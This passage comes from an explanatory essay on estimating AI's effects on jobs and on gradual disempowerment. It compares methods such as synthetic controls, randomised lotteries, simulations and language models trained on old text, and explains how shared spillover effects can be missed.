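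It can be hard to decide which variables belong in the regression, and education is an example. In the ADP data, the most exposed fifth of occupations lost 18% relative to the least exposed, an estimate five times its standard error. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halved to 9%, which is 1.7 times its standard error.

If the pandemic harmed students' education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers, education is a rival cause and the lower figure is better. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and allowing for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. The nurse would make the same mistake if she estimated the effect of the housing estate while holding the number of cars constant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues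 treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right until someone can measure the two routes separately.

### Estimating a world without AI

Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers can run some real experiments, and they have several other ways to estimate what would have happened without AI.

| Method | What stands in for the world without AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered adoption | Firms that adopt AI later | Early and late adopters would have followed the same trend |
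| Synthetic control | A weighted average of places without AI that matched the affected place beforehand | The match would have lasted |
| Experiment | People or firms that a lottery leaves without AI | They are unaffected by those who have it |
| Simulation | A model of the economy with AI removed | The model describes correctly how people behave |
| Language model trained on old text | Its predictions for later years | The old text is enough to predict everything AI didn't cause |

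Staggered adoption lets researchers compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't yet, in the same months, so interest rates and elections affect both groups. However, firms choose when to adopt, and one that expects to grow may buy AI and hire staff for the same reason. Firms may also stop hiring before they adopt because they expect to need fewer people, which makes the change after adoption look too small. And a company that adopted AI in 2023 got a much weaker system than one that adopts it in 2026, so an average of the two effects may describe neither.

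A *synthetic control* suits a change in one place. Suppose one state lets AI decide most benefit claims from 2027 and the others wait until 2030. Researchers could find a mix of other states, such as 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third, whose combined record of successful appeals matched the first state's from 2015 to 2026. The gap after 2027 would estimate the effect of AI. But with 49 states to choose from and only 12 yearly values, the weights could fit the noise perfectly but have no predictive value. Researchers should choose the weights using the early years and test them on the later years before 2027, much as fingerprint studies use separate samples of noise.

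A government could use a lottery to choose 100 of 200 local councils, offer them AI assistants, and compare how the two groups respond to residents' complaints. The lottery keeps differences between councils that would choose to adopt AI and those that wouldn't from biasing the comparison. But such experiments usually last months, and gradual disempowerment is expected to take much longer. Councils that know they are in a trial may also supervise the AI more closely than they would in ordinary use.

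Researchers can simulate whole economies over long periods, with and without AI. But if the modeller assumes that displaced workers find new jobs within a year, the simulation will show little lasting harm, mostly because of that assumption. Researchers can at least test a model on an earlier change, such as the spread of office computers, without adjusting it to fit what happened.

The newest idea is to use AI to estimate what the world would have been like without it. In the interview that Wilbin summarises, David Duvenaud describes language models trained only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950. Researchers can then test these models on later events. He proposes them for forecasting, but a similar model could help with attribution. Researchers could train one on text up to October 2022, use it to predict young people's employment in 2026, and compare the prediction with the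 real figure.

The difference would reflect every surprise since 2022, such as wars and changes in interest rates, as well as AI. Giving the model later news about those events might build some of AI's effects into its prediction, because AI may have influenced the events too. Researchers would also need to know how wrong such predictions usually are. If models trained on text up to 1990, 1998 and 2006 missed youth employment four years later by 5% on average, a 3% difference in 2026 would be little evidence of an effect from AI. These tests would serve as control runs, but there are few past periods to test, and any text from after the cutoff in the training data would make the model look more accurate than it is.

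### Effects that reach everyone

Comparing AI users with non-users seems the simplest method, and it can give a surprisingly positive result. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a Ramp and Revelio Labs study of more than 21,000 American firms. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption.

This is evidence against the idea that firms replace junior staff as soon as they buy AI, but it does not show that AI created jobs for young people overall. Successful firms may have had money for both AI and new staff, and they may have taken customers from firms without AI.

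Suppose two groups of firms each employ 100 junior workers. One group adopts AI and takes customers from the other. The adopters grow to 110 junior workers, and the other group shrinks to 80. A researcher who compared the two groups would credit AI with 30 extra jobs at the adopters, even though the total fell from 200 to 190.

The comparison also misses any effect that both groups share:

change at users = shared effect + effect of own use

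change at non-users = shared effect

difference = effect of own use

If clients of every law firm start using chatbots for simple contracts, firms with and without AI may all hire 10% fewer juniors. Comparing the two groups would then show no difference and miss AI's effect on hiring. Climate scientists would make the same mistake if they tested the effect of carbon dioxide by comparing temperatures in countries that burn a lot of coal with those in countries that burn little. The gas spreads around the world, so both groups warm.

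Many of the harms of gradual disempowerment would be shared in this way. A woman who never uses AI still lives under the same government as her neighbours who do, so if officials stop listening to citizens, they stop listening to her too.

Comparing whole places captures more of these effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use AI most, with the smallest drop in the states that use it least. But states with heavy AI use probably also have more remote work, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

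A two-stage lottery could do better. A government might choose 20 towns at random and offer AI to 80% of their firms, then choose another 20 and offer it to only 20%. If firms *without* AI cut junior jobs by 8% in the first set of towns and by 2% in the second, the 6-point difference must come from other firms' use of AI or from chance. This design would still miss effects that spread to all 40 towns, such as a change in national law or in what students decide to study. To measure those, researchers have to compare countries or, as Kobak and colleagues did, compare with earlier years. A slow change in political influence may not show as clear a break as the one in medical vocabulary.
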